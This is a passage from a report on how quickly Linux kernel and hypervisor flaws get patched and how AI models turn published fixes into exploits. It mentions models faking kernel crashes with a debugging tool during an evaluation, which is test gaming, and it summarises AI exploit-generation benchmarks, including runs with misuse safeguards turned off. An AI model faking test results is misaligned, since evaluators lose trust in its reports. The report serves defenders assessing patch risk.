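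According to Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-002 Cryptographic Subsystem Privilege Escalation* (2026), the company rated the flaw "Important", which is below its highest rating, but hurried the fixes. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026051202* (2026) dates one update for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8 to 12 May, 41 days after the mainline fix and 13 days after the exploit came out. Red Hat may have released others earlier. In May, the open-source news site FOSS Force (2026) took what it called a "cursory look" at the main distributions and listed kernel updates as the fix for all of them, but gave no dates.

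| Distribution | Position on 29–30 April | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Fedora 42 and later | Updated kernels, but no notice about the flaw | No further kernel needed for this flaw |
| Ubuntu 20.04 to 24.04 | No fixed kernel; a block from 30 April | Early security cycle from 3 May |
| Ubuntu 26.04 | Not affected | Nothing needed |
| Red Hat Enterprise Linux | Notice, but no update | An update for version 8 on 12 May, possibly not the first |
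| Amazon Linux, SUSE | Notice, but no update | Kernel updates, which FOSS Force listed in May |

Until the updates arrived, operators had to rely on blocking the vulnerable part. Theori had published a short command for this, but Rainbolt (2026) passed on a warning in the oss-security discussion that it would not work on some common enterprise kernels, because their makers had built the part in permanently and administrators could not simply unload it. Rainbolt also found that Bluetooth, Wi-Fi and disk-encryption programs in Debian contained code that used the part, though none had yet failed in tests. CERT-EU was more confident that disk encryption and other common uses would keep working. An operator with thousands of customers would have had good reason to test the block before relying on either assessment.

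Like Theori, CERT-EU advised operators to start with the machines that run code for people they do not fully trust, such as container hosts and servers for automatic software builds.

### How Cloudflare patched its fleet

Cloudflare, which carries internet traffic for other companies' websites, builds its own kernels, so it does not have to wait for a Linux distribution to release a fix. It still had no fix for most of its servers on the day of the disclosure. Arges, Zaman and Islam describe the following days from inside the company in *How Cloudflare responded to the “Copy Fail” Linux vulnerability*. Their account is unusually detailed, but it is a company's description of its own success.

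Cloudflare has hundreds of thousands of servers in data centres across 330 cities. It bases its kernels on the long-term versions of Linux and builds a new one about once a week, whenever the developers publish fixes. Each build goes first to test data centres. An automatic system then restarts the servers that handle customers' traffic, group by group. The machines that manage the network follow a separate timetable that depends on their work.

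The company describes its restarts as a four-week cycle but says in its conclusion that it deploys Linux updates every two weeks. Both figures could be right if a new release starts rolling out every two weeks and takes four weeks to reach every server, but Arges and colleagues do not explain the difference. The four-week figure is safer for estimating when the last server gets a fix because it refers specifically to restarts.

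With this routine, Cloudflare has usually installed a fix before most people hear of the flaw, because the long-term kernels tend to include the fix weeks earlier. The routine failed with Copy Fail for a reason outside the company, as most of its servers ran version 6.12, one of the five older kernels that had not received the backport. A smaller group had begun to move to version 6.18, which had contained the fix since 11 April.

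| Time (UTC) | What Cloudflare did |
|---|---|
| 29 April, 16:00 | The flaw became public |
| 29 April, about 21:00 | Staff began to assess which servers were exposed |
| 29 April, 22:52 | Security staff confirmed that existing monitoring could recognise the exploit |
| 29 April, evening | Engineers tried a first block in a test data centre and withdrew it |
| 30 April, about 17:00 | They decided to repair version 6.12 instead of hurrying the move to 6.18 |
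| 30 April, evening | They put a second block on the fleet |
| 4 May, morning | Automatic restarts resumed with the repaired kernel |

The first block switched off the vulnerable part altogether, as Theori had recommended. In the test data centre, Cloudflare found that one of its own services needed that part. Overnight, engineers wrote a narrower block that let only approved programs use it. Before turning the new block on, they collected data from across the fleet to make sure no other service would break. The narrower block was in place little more than a day after the disclosure and needed no restart.

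Meanwhile, the backport for version 6.12 came out, and Cloudflare's automatic system built a patched kernel from it. Arges and colleagues write that the company could roll out patched kernels "within hours" of the backport's release. Their timeline suggests this means building the kernel and starting the tests, because the fleet's automatic restarts with the new kernel began only on 4 May, four days after Greg KH announced the backports. Staff then manually restarted the servers that had gone through the restart routine earlier that week and missed the patched kernel.

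Cloudflare also searched the previous 48 hours of its logs for signs that somebody had used the flaw against it before the disclosure, and found none. Arges and colleagues write that they would have seen an attack from before the flaw was publicly known, but the search does not fully support this. A skilled reader could have built an exploit from the public fix at any time in the previous four weeks, and the log search would have missed an attack in mid-April unless the attacker had left other traces. The company also checked its system files and network connections for such traces and reported finding none.

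The remaining servers restarted at the normal pace after 4 May. Cloudflare doesn't say when the last one finished, but a full four-week cycle would have ended around 1 June, giving that server a patch latency of 61 days from the mainline fix. Of those days, 29 passed before the developers announced the missing backport, four while Cloudflare tested the repaired kernel, and up to 28 while the server waited to restart. A two-week cycle would have ended around 18 May, after 47 days. In either case, the block protected the server from the evening of 30 April, so it was open to the published exploit for about one day.

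## How long do hypervisors stay unpatched?

Companies that run their own hypervisors can take more than a year to patch them, while some cloud providers patch every host within two weeks of a flaw's disclosure. In March 2025, internet scans found 41,450 machines running VMware's ESXi hypervisor without a critical new fix. Ten months later, the count was still above 30,000. After a flaw in KVM, the hypervisor in the Linux kernel, became public in July 2026, the cloud companies DigitalOcean and OVHcloud finished patching in 8 and 11 days, respectively. The two companies reported these patch times themselves, and outsiders can check very little of what they reported.

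### ESXi on companies' own servers

On 4 March 2025, Broadcom, which owns VMware, released fixes for three flaws that attackers were already using. Security researcher Kevin Beaumont, quoted in Cybersecurity Dive, said an attacker could combine them to escape from a virtual machine and take over the host. The attacker first needs administrator rights inside the virtual machine.

The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans the internet daily for vulnerable machines, has counted the ESXi machines that lack the fix for the worst of the three, CVE-2025-22224. SecurityWeek (2026) reported the latest count in the table below. The table also covers a flaw from July 2025, using figures from Cyber Security News' *VMware ESXi Servers Vulnerable* (2025), and an older flaw, using figures from Rapid7's *Nearly 19,000 ESXi Servers Still Vulnerable to CVE-2021-21974* (2023).

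| Flaw | Date of count | Visible ESXi machines without the fix | Time since the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2021-21974 | February 2023 | Nearly 19,000 | Almost two years |
| CVE-2025-22224 | 4 March 2025 | 41,450 | Same day |
| CVE-2025-22224 | 5 March 2025 | 37,322 | 1 day |
| CVE-2025-22224 | 8 January 2026 | Over 30,000 | 310 days |
| CVE-2025-41236 | 19 July 2025 | 17,238 | Under three weeks |
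| CVE-2025-41236 | 10 August 2025 | Only marginally fewer | About four weeks |

The count of machines vulnerable to CVE-2025-22224 fell by 10% in the first day, although some of that may be ordinary variation between scans. Over the next 309 days it fell by at most 7,322, or about 24 machines a day. If it kept falling by the same daily percentage as in those 309 days, it would take at least 2.7 years to halve.

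That is far slower than the average for flaws that attackers are known to use. Qualys found that 13% of the cases it recorded of such flaws were still unfixed half a year after CISA listed them. CISA listed this one in March 2025. The two groups of owners differ, though, because Qualys' customers pay for a scanner, while a company that leaves its hypervisor open to the internet is probably careless about other things too.

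Some owners could not patch their hypervisors. A fault in Broadcom's support website stopped some customers with downgraded licences from downloading the March fixes, and owners of versions that Broadcom no longer supports had no fix to download. The security firm Huntress examined a set of attack programs for these flaws that covers 155 builds of ESXi, from version 5.1 to 8.0, including unsupported versions. Huntress thinks the programs may date from February 2024, a year before the fixes. If so, prompt patching would not have stopped their first users.

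The July 2025 flaw could be fixed with an ordinary update, but heise online's *VMware ESXi, Fusion, Workstation* reported that hardly any administrators had installed it after four weeks.

### What the scans miss

Shadowserver's scanners read a version number from outside. Paganini (2024) reported that the foundation called the machines it counted for an earlier ESXi flaw "potentially vulnerable" because it could not detect workarounds or check the other conditions an attack required. Totals also vary widely between scanners. In March 2025, Shadowserver found more than 41,000 affected machines, while the company Netlas found about 7,000, according to SecurityWeek.

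Shadowserver's own counts are also hard to reconcile. ESXi updates include earlier fixes, so a machine that lacks the March 2025 fix should also lack the July one. Yet Shadowserver found only 17,238 machines without the July fix, and half a year later it found more than 30,000 without the March one. The two checks presumably cover different versions of ESXi. Tracking one count over time is safer than comparing counts for different flaws, though the machines counted in January may not all be the same ones counted in March.

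The scans miss every ESXi server behind a firewall, which is probably most of them. A firewall gives little protection against these flaws, because the attacker starts from a virtual machine that is already on the server. Owners may also not notice an attack. Beaumont calls ESXi a "black box" because the usual monitoring programs do not run on it.

A newer group of ESXi flaws shows that large clouds can also be slow to get a fix when another company makes the hypervisor. Google's VMware Engine service rents out servers that run ESXi. On 29 July 2026, Google announced in Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2026) that it was applying Broadcom's patches for several flaws rated critical, and on 31 July it described the work as still in progress. There was no known workaround. Google could not write its own fix, as it can for KVM, because ESXi's source code is not public.

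### Januscape

Fixes for KVM go through the same stages as other Linux kernel fixes. Januscape (CVE-2026-53359), a KVM vulnerability that had been in the code since 2010, lets someone inside a virtual machine crash or take over the host. Hyunwoo Kim discovered both Januscape and Dirty Frag.

VirtFusion, which makes software for managing virtual machines, dates the mainline fix to 16 June 2026 in its notice *Januscape (CVE-2026-53359)*. The stable kernels got the fix on Saturday 4 July, and the flaw became public on Monday 6 July, so an operator who followed the stable releases closely had one weekend to install the fix.

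Most operators had no patch to install. Cozystack's *Security Advisory — CVE-2026-53359 ("Januscape")* (2026) warned users of its cloud software that Talos Linux, the operating system beneath most of their clusters, had no release with a repaired kernel. Claranet (2026), which manages servers for other companies, had the same problem with Proxmox, a popular system for running virtual machines. According to Arnold's *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available* (2026), on 11 July, 25 days after the mainline Linux kernel was fixed, Canonical still listed the fix as pending for all seven Ubuntu releases it covered, from 14.04 to 26.04. Talos later shipped a repaired kernel, and Cozystack's *Fixing CVE-2026-53359 (Januscape) and CVE-2026-46113 on Talos Linux* (2026) told users to upgrade to it.

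To exploit the flaw, an attacker needs root inside a virtual machine, which anyone who rents one normally has. The host must also allow nested virtualisation, which lets a virtual machine run its own hypervisor and virtual machines. Cozystack's advisory describes the feature as on by default. It is also becoming more common in the large clouds. InfoQ's *AWS Introduces Nested Virtualization on EC2 Instances* (2026) reported that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, introduced it in early 2026 on three families of ordinary rented machines. AWS does not charge extra for it. A company that rents virtual machines and runs its AI agents in microVMs inside them depends on this feature.

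Customers who did not use nested virtualization were still at risk. Google warned that any virtual machine on its Intel hosts that support nesting was potentially at risk, because a neighbouring one might attack the host they shared. On distributions that let every user create virtual machines, such as Red Hat Enterprise Linux, an ordinary user could also exploit the flaw to gain root on the machine itself, according to Linux Magazine's *New Linux Flaw Lets Attackers Escape VMs*.

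Operators without a fix could turn off nested virtualization. On Talos, this required restarting each machine, so operators who did it had to interrupt their customers twice, once for the workaround and again for the repaired kernel.

The published program only crashes the host, although Cozystack wrote that the flaw came out with "a working exploit". Arnold also describes the program as causing a crash, but notes that some reports claimed a full exploit existed. A crash is still serious on a shared machine, since one host on OVHcloud's cheaper service can carry several hundred customers' machines. When OVHcloud tried the program on an unpatched host, the host went down in about two minutes. UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* (2026) reported no known attacks.

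### What Google paid for the full exploit

A private program that takes over the host almost certainly existed. Kim says Januscape was used in a successful zero-day attack in kvmCTF, a Google programme that pays researchers for breaking KVM. Participants log in to a virtual machine in Google's laboratory and try to obtain a "flag", which proves their exploit worked. Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026) reports that the flaw earned $250,000.

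The payment is useful evidence because somebody actually made it for one working escape. It is weaker evidence of what a criminal or an intelligence service would pay. They might offer more, since a large cloud has thousands of similar hosts that each hold many customers' data, or less, since the exploit loses most of its value once operators install a fix. The sum may also reflect a time when such exploits were rarer. Between June and November 2026, researchers published four flaws that let a virtual machine reach its KVM host.

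Google presumably knew about Januscape before other providers, which learned of it only when it became public. If Kim used it as a zero-day in kvmCTF, Google could have known about it before the mainline fix of 16 June.

### The other KVM flaws of 2026

ITScape (CVE-2026-46316) came first. Kim (2026) published the exploit in *ITScape* on 10 June, when an embargo agreed with the Linux distributions ended, and called it the first publicly known exploit for escaping from KVM on Arm processors. It does not work on the Intel and AMD machines that make up most server fleets. As with Januscape, the attacker needs root in the virtual machine, according to VirtFusion's *ITScape (CVE-2026-46316)*. AWS lists the fix in *ALAS2023-2026-1894* (2026), an Amazon Linux notice published on 22 June, but may have added the fix to the notice when revising it on 29 July.

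The Hacker News (2026) gives an unusually complete timeline for Zapscape (CVE-2026-64561). Kim reported the flaw to the kernel's security team on 11 July, and the fix entered mainline on 21 July. The distributions were told through their private mailing list on 1 August, under a five-day embargo, and Kim went public on 6 August. The fix had already been in the public source code for 11 days when the embargo began, so the embargo kept only the explanation secret. VirtFusion's *Zapscape (CVE-2026-64561)* gives the flaw a severity score of 7.0, lower than Copy Fail's 7.8, although a customer who exploited Zapscape could take over the whole host.

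The newest of the four, CVE-2026-99312, affects AMD hosts with nested virtualization enabled. Stable kernels with the fix already existed when the flaw became public on 18 November, but three days later KBY Technologies' *KVM CVE-2026-99312* found that Debian's stable releases still lacked the fix.

### How clouds patch hosts that are in use

A cloud provider can patch a host by restarting it, with or without first moving its running virtual machines elsewhere, or by live patching, which replaces the faulty code in the running kernel's memory without a restart. According to DigitalOcean's *Live Migrations*, the company moves virtual machines for maintenance and upgrades, and its system looks for a host in the same data centre with enough room.

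Providers used all three methods for Januscape.

| Provider | Main method | Position on disclosure | All hosts patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Live patching | Patches "deploying" on 6 July | No date given |
| DigitalOcean | Live patching for most hosts | Not given | 8 days after disclosure |
| OVHcloud | Restarting hosts | Alerted on 7 July | Day 11 of the operation |

DigitalOcean could not live-patch several hundred hosts because their kernels were too old. The company upgraded some of these hosts after moving customers off them, and prepared a separate patch for others (Lisko, 2026, *Patching at Fleet Scale, Twice*).

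OVHcloud, a French company, had more machines to deal with, running about a million virtual machines on tens of thousands of KVM hosts. *CVE-2026-53359 (Januscape) patch campaign* (Levrard, 2026) gives the fullest account of such an operation, and is fairly believable because it includes the company's mistakes. Engineers adapted the fix to OVHcloud's own kernels on the afternoon of the alert and had a tested kernel that evening. Restarts began the next morning in Sydney, where OVHcloud had few hosts and night fell during European office hours.

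OVHcloud had considered less disruptive methods. It rejected live patching because that would have required loosening the kernel's protections, and a faulty patch could have destabilised the fleet. Switching off nesting would have broken an unknown number of customers' systems, and OVHcloud needed the feature to move running machines between hosts. Moving every virtual machine would have taken months, since each has to be copied whole across the network. The company did this only for a small number of sensitive machines, including more than 4,300 that ran customers' databases.

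So it restarted almost everything without asking customers for permission. It first installed the repaired kernel on the hosts' disks, so any host an attacker crashed would come back with the fix. It tried not to restart two hosts at once if both held machines from the same customer's project. It also paused restarts in a region when too many hosts there failed to come back. The limit was 15 in the largest regions and 5 elsewhere.

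On the first night, 20 to 30 of about 6,000 hosts did not come back online by themselves, often because of faulty memory or other hardware. Some virtual machines stayed off after their host had restarted. Several had corrupted data, probably because the restart interrupted a disk write. OVHcloud then gave machines 60 seconds to shut down. Some customers learned of the operation only when their service stopped.

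DigitalOcean patched its last hosts 28 days after the mainline fix, and OVHcloud took about 31 days. Cloudflare's last servers probably waited longer for the repaired Copy Fail kernel, but a block protected them in the meantime. OVHcloud had no such protection, which is much of the reason it hurried. Levrard writes that the company had never restarted its fleet this quickly. In earlier cases it had waited for hosts to empty as customers came and went. It expects to need the emergency procedure again.

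European research computing sites had less time. In *Linux kernel “Januscape” vulnerability* (2026), EGI told them on 7 July to patch, apply the workaround or switch off affected services by 15 July, a deadline DigitalOcean would have met with a day to spare. EGI threatened to suspend sites that failed to act.

### Patching before the flaw is public

Providers can patch hosts before a flaw becomes public if they hear of it early. In the summer of 2026, DigitalOcean had to fix a weakness in Safe RET, a protection on AMD processors. The weakness could leak information between programs or customers. Live patching did not work for this flaw, so the company had to restart about 1,600 hosts in 12 regions. It had received advance notice, and Lisko reports that staff tested the new kernels, moved customers' machines and restarted every host before the flaw became public. DigitalOcean (2026) then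 told customers that its AMD fleet had the fix and that they did not need to do anything.

This practice is at least a decade old. Over a weekend in December 2015, IBM and the hosting company Linode warned customers about upcoming maintenance, and IBM scheduled its restarts for a six-hour window that Tuesday. Fortune (2015) could report only that the cause "appears to be" a flaw in the Xen hypervisor.

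Early notice helps a provider more when it can empty more hosts at once. Kutlay (2026), in *Keeping a Hypervisor Fleet Up to Date with Minimal Customer Disruption*, describes a scheduling system at the cloud company Akamai that plans host updates together with the moves of customers' machines. It limits how many hosts are out of service at a time and how many of one customer's machines move at once, and engineers review the plan before it runs. Both limits reduce disruption for customers but slow the rollout, and a five-day embargo like the one for Zapscape leaves little time for a slower rollout.

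Even so, Google announced on 7 August, a day after Zapscape was disclosed, that it had live-patched all affected hosts. Google did not say in its bulletin whether it had used the time since the public fix of 21 July or had received private notice.

### What customers can check

Customers who rent a virtual machine can check its kernel version but not the host's. For that, they mostly have to rely on the provider's announcements, which vary a lot in detail. In its bulletin on Januscape, Google said that it was rolling out patches to all its hosts, but not how many it had patched or when it would finish. When a hypervisor flaw called Venom became public in 2015, Amazon assured customers that there was "no risk to AWS customer data or instances", a statement that Fortune's *Amazon says its cloud not bitten by Venom flaw* (2015) called "detail-free". Rackspace, a competitor, admitted that its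 fix would take effect only after customers' machines had been switched off and on again.

Customers can tell that something has happened when a host restarts. Live patching and live migration avoid the interruption but also remove that sign, so the best-run providers may be the hardest to check. Providers also have a reason to withhold information while they patch. OVHcloud at first published no status page because it did not want to reveal which hosts were still unpatched, and Levrard argues that more publicity would have tempted customers to try the crash program.

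Customers can ask whether their provider allows nested virtualisation on shared hosts. The answer would have told them whether Januscape could affect them. Terra Security, whose researcher found the November flaw, says many of the clouds it surveyed were safe because they had not enabled nesting on AMD machines. DigitalOcean had enabled it, and the researcher proved this by reading the host's memory from a rented virtual server. Few customers could run such a test, and they should not try it on a host that also runs other people's machines.

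## How fast can AI models turn a published fix into a working exploit?

In April 2024, Fang, Bindu and colleagues reported in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* that OpenAI's GPT-4 could exploit 87% of a set of 15 publicly disclosed flaws. They gave the model the public descriptions of the flaws, a terminal and access to the web. The 87% counts every flaw that GPT-4 exploited at least once in five tries. The success rate for a single try was 40%, and each exploit cost about $8.80. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only one of the 15, even with five tries. Most of the flaws were in web software, and none was in a kernel. The flaws were also fairly easy to exploit, since Fang and colleagues estimated that a human expert would need half an hour for each.

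Kernel flaws are much harder to exploit, but models can now exploit them too. In tests from 2026, models turned published kernel fixes into programs that take full control of a machine, usually within a day. Each exploit cost roughly $1,700 to $2,000, including the cost of failed attempts. The models failed on most of the fixes they tried.

### From a kernel patch to a crash

To build an exploit, an attacker first has to trigger the flaw, and a model can often do this within minutes. In February 2026, Pu and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max on the patches for 100 Linux kernel flaws. For each flaw, the model received the patch and the kernel's source code from just before the fix. It could run that kernel in a virtual machine but could not search the internet. It succeeded if it wrote a program that crashed the kernel. The researchers checked the apparent successes by hand and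 rejected those in which a model had faked the crash with a debugging tool.

The model triggered 56 of the 100 flaws in one run. Including failures, attempts took 19 minutes and cost $4.02 on average, which comes to about $7 per crash. No successful attempt took more than 34 minutes. A second run triggered 52 flaws, including some the first had missed, and the combined total levelled off at 64 after further runs. The model triggered 29% of the flaws that depend on the exact timing of two operations, compared with 64% of the others.

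The model triggered six of the 13 flaws whose patch messages did not mention a bug anyone could trigger, for example because the developer had presented the change as a simplification. It triggered six of the eight whose messages explained how to do it. Both groups are small, but developers cannot count on a vague message to hide a security fix.

The model was probably not just reproducing published exploits from its training data, because it did nearly as well on flaws fixed after that data ended (52%) as on earlier ones (59%). But a model would probably do worse on fixes picked at random, because people had already exploited every flaw in this test. The flaws all came from kernelCTF, a Google programme that pays researchers for exploits against the Linux kernel.

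These results are also only crashes, not exploits.

### How many crashes become exploits?

*CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could trigger and then exploit 100 flaws in ordinary programs, such as image readers and compression tools. The models were given only the compiled programs from before and after each fix. An exploit counted as successful if it obtained a secret that only the administrator could read. GPT-5.6 triggered 88 of the flaws and exploited 20. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 triggered 85 and exploited 6.

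The researchers also measured how much a fix helps an attacker. On a set of 20 flaws, GPT-5.6 built two exploits when it had only the old program and five when it also had the repaired one. The sample is small, but the result supports the idea that a patch leads attackers to a usable flaw. When the researchers turned on the usual protections against memory attacks, GPT-5.6 could exploit only two of the 20 programs it had exploited without them.

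*Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could build one component of a kernel exploit, such as the ability to overwrite a chosen location in the kernel's memory. This is a step between causing a crash and building a full exploit. Given a description and the patch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 14 of 25 Linux tasks and 1 of 20 Windows tasks. When the researchers also gave it a program that triggered the flaw, it succeeded in 23 Linux tasks and 8 Windows tasks.

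A public program that crashes a machine, like the one for Januscape, therefore saves an attacker a lot of work even if it cannot take the machine over. The low Windows score is less useful for predicting the future, because Opus 4.6 dates from February 2026 and a stronger Anthropic model had built full Windows exploits by June.

### Anthropic's tests on Firefox and Windows

That model was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. In June 2026, Xiao and colleagues tested it and several of the company's public models with the safeguards against misuse turned off.

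The Firefox test covered 18 security patches for the browser's JavaScript engine, which runs the programs in web pages. For each patch, the models received the source code change, the name of the affected part, Mozilla's severity rating, and working copies of the engine from before and after the fix, but not the original bug report. To count as an exploit, a program had to read a secret from a file that JavaScript normally cannot reach, and it had to fail on the repaired engine.

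The Windows test used 21 kernel flaws from January and February 2026, after the models' training data ended. The models had no source code, so they worked from the compiled files, a partial reconstruction of the code, a comparison of the unpatched and patched versions, and Microsoft's short public notice. The exploit had to give an ordinary account full control of a virtual machine running Windows Server 2025.

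| Mythos Preview's results | Firefox engine | Windows kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Patches tested | 18 | 21 |
| Flaws triggered | 14 | 18 |
| Time to the first crash | About 12 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Time to all the crashes | About 3 hours | Under 6 hours |
| Working exploits | 8 | 8 |

The crashes on Windows cost about $2,200 in total. The eight exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each. On Firefox, all eight exploits were ready after roughly 12 hours.

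These times are best cases. The researchers made three attempts at each flaw and reported the fastest, and the Windows times leave out about two hours of preparation for the whole set of files. But an attacker can run several attempts at once and use whichever finishes first, so the times are realistic for anyone willing to pay for the extra attempts.

The public models were much weaker at turning a triggered flaw into a working exploit. Claude Opus 4.8 triggered 11 of the Firefox flaws and 15 of the Windows flaws, not far behind Mythos Preview, but it built only two Firefox exploits and no complete Windows exploit. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 built one Firefox exploit each.

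With each fix, Microsoft publishes a forecast of how likely attackers are to exploit the flaw. It rated 14 of the 21 flaws "Exploitation Less Likely" or "Exploitation Unlikely". Mythos Preview triggered 13 of these 14 and took full control of the machine through one rated "Exploitation Unlikely".

Microsoft was forecasting exploitation, so the crashes alone do not prove its ratings wrong. But the totals suggest that the ratings missed more than one exploit. Mythos Preview triggered 18 flaws, only five of which were among the seven with higher ratings. Unless it exploited a flaw it had failed to trigger, at least three of its eight exploits must have used flaws with low ratings. Xiao and colleagues point out that Microsoft bases its forecasts on what human researchers can do. An operator who uses those forecasts to decide which fixes can wait may need to be more careful now.

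Xiao and colleagues estimate that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight Windows exploits before any device on the Autopatch schedule received the update. Even if the work had taken ten days instead of hours, the exploits would have been ready before the forced restart on day 11.

Firefox users would have had even less chance to protect themselves. The fixes in the test had been public in Mozilla's source code for a median of 19 days before the release that contained them. If Mythos Preview had started on the day Mozilla published the first fix it turned into an exploit, it would have had the exploit 18 days before users could install the fix. Linux fixes also become public before users can install them, and the delay is often longer.

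### Two very different results for the Linux kernel

Anthropic first tested Mythos Preview on Linux patches in April 2026. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave the model a list of 100 known kernel flaws from 2024 and 2025 and asked it to choose those that looked exploitable. It chose 40, and they then asked it to write a local privilege escalation exploit for each, using other flaws if necessary. More than half of the attempts succeeded without human help, with the kernel's defences turned on.

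The researchers describe two of these exploits in detail. Both need a permission that ordinary users don't have on most well-protected machines. The researchers also say that Mythos Preview took hours to write some exploits that experienced security testers expected to take weeks.

The same model did far worse in a test led by university researchers. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave models a description of each flaw and a program that triggered it, but not the patch, so it measures how well models turn a crash into an exploit rather than how well they work from a fix. Mythos Preview exploited 12 of the 193 Linux kernel flaws and GPT-5.5 exploited 22. No other model exploited more than one. When the researchers turned on two standard kernel defences and repeated the successful cases, the totals fell to 3 and 8.

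Much of the difference probably comes from which flaws the model had to try. Mythos Preview could skip 60 of the 100 flaws in Anthropic's test but had to try all 193 in ExploitGym. Many of those came from syzbot, an automated system that finds kernel bugs, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some flaws in their collection may be impossible to exploit.

ExploitGym also had a two-hour limit. When the researchers gave Mythos Preview six hours, it was still finding new exploits late in the run, though they report this result only for all kinds of software combined. In the Android study described below, the median kernel exploit took more than 14 hours, so a two-hour limit would have ruled out most of the kernel exploits.

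The scoring also left out break-ins that would be just as useful to an attacker, because a model got credit only for exploiting the flaw that the researchers had assigned. Across all the software in ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 broke into its target 210 times, but in 90 of those cases it used a different flaw.

ExploitGym's kernel results are best read as a minimum for models with little time and no choice of target. Anthropic's test is closer to what an attacker would do, but the company was testing its own product. The Android study gives a better estimate of time and cost because the researchers accounted for every flaw they considered and included the cost of the failures.

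### From Linux fixes to exploits on phones

Android phones run a modified version of the Linux kernel, so a flaw in Linux may also affect them. In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026), who had also both worked on Patch-to-PoC, tested how many public Linux fixes a model could turn into exploits for phones. They used GPT-5.6, which was publicly available, and started with all the Linux flaws that received CVE records between January 2024 and September 2026.

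| Stage | Flaws remaining |
|---|---|
| Linux flaws with CVE records | 10,301 |
| Possibly within reach of an ordinary Android app | 1,233 |
| Likely to corrupt memory or reveal data | 612 |
| Present and apparently reachable in a suitable Android kernel | 152 |
| Triggered by the model from an ordinary app | 38 |
| Exploited by the model, with independent verification | 17 |

The last stage required an app without special permissions to take full control of a freshly started virtual phone and read a secret file. The normal defences were on, and the model had no other access to the phone. A separate review confirmed that each exploit used the intended flaw.

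The successful exploits took a median of 14.3 hours of the model's working time and cost a median of $321. Including screening and failed attempts, the 17 exploits cost $28,770 to build, or $1,692 each. That is about five times the median cost of a successful attempt and close to what Anthropic spent on Windows. Making the exploits more reliable and adapting them to other kernels cost extra.

GPT-5.6 might have built more exploits with a larger budget. It triggered 21 flaws without exploiting them. It reached the $1,250 spending limit on 16 of these and concluded that no exploit was possible for the other five. People had already published exploits for 10 of the 38 flaws. GPT-5.6 could not look these up, but it built its own for seven of the 10.

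Most of the exploits were reliable. Shehada and Qian tried each one ten times on a fresh virtual phone, and the median success rate was 90%, though two succeeded only 30% and 10% of the time. The model also adapted its exploits to other kernels in all 34 attempts, at a median cost of about $12 for a newer kernel on the same branch and $33 for one on a neighbouring branch. On physical Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 phones, it succeeded in 12 of 14 trials.

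Running an unusual kernel version now gives operators less protection than it used to. Distributions maintain many slightly different kernels, and adapting an exploit to each one used to require more expert work. At these prices, an attacker could adapt an exploit to dozens of versions for less than the first one cost.

The fixes took a median of 181 days to get from Linux to a Pixel phone, based on only eight combinations of a flaw and a phone model. In nine others, the phone still had no fix when the study ended, after a median of at least 154 days. Google's Android kernels usually got the fixes much earlier. In the 201 cases where a kernel branch was vulnerable and later received the fix, the median delay was 21.5 days.

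One of the 17 exploits used a Dirty Frag flaw. A public exploit for that flaw had existed since May, but the Pixel 9 still received the fix at least 90 days after it was available in the corresponding Android kernel. Only three of the 17 flaws had appeared in Google's Android security bulletins.

### Finding the fixes that matter

An attacker who wants to turn a fix into an exploit first has to notice it among thousands of others. Shehada and Qian found that a model could do this sorting cheaply. After a simple filter removed fixes to parts of Linux that Android apps cannot reach, GPT-5.6 reviewed the remaining 1,233 for about 61 cents each.

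Linux received about 18 CVE records a day in the first nine months of 2026, and reviewing all of them at that price would cost around $11 a day. The number of records therefore no longer gives operators much protection. The model would still shortlist many harmless bugs, since most of the flaws that passed this review did not lead to an exploit.

Attackers do not need to wait for CVE records either. Shehada and Qian estimate that this first review would have cost about $15,000 if they had applied it to all of the more than 200,000 Linux changes in the 33 months they studied. It would then have covered fixes without a CVE record, such as the fix for Copy Fail, which had none for its first three weeks. They did not run this larger search, and testing the extra candidates would have added to the cost.

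### How far behind are open-weight models?

The companies that run the strongest models can refuse to help with attacks. When Wang and colleagues left OpenAI's normal safety filters on, GPT-5.5 produced no exploits. But anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, notes that users who do this can get around the model's safeguards.

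For much of 2026, open-weight models could trigger flaws but seldom exploit them. Kimi K3 triggered 64 of the 100 flaws in CyberBinGym and exploited none. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, exploited four flaws in ExploitGym, all in ordinary programs rather than the kernel.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, with earlier closed models. It estimated that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months in earlier tests. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks, but only as well as the older Opus 4.5 on longer ones. Since a kernel exploit can take a model many hours, the gap on longer tasks is probably the better guide here.

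GLM-5.3 followed in August. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, it scores more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on tests of exploitation. Z.ai achieved this by training the same base model further, and says the ability grew faster than it expected. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company was concerned enough to delay releasing the model's files by two weeks.

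After Anthropic tested the model, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concluded that it can build complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview could. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Z.ai's own warning and an assessment by CAISI also point to a large improvement. With the two-week delay, Z.ai planned to release the files less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

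None of the kernel tests above included GLM-5.3, so its success rate and cost per kernel exploit may differ from those of Mythos Preview or GPT-5.6. Still, an operator should not rely on the companies behind the closed models to keep this ability away from attackers. Restricting Mythos Preview gave defenders a few months to prepare.

### What carries over to shared servers

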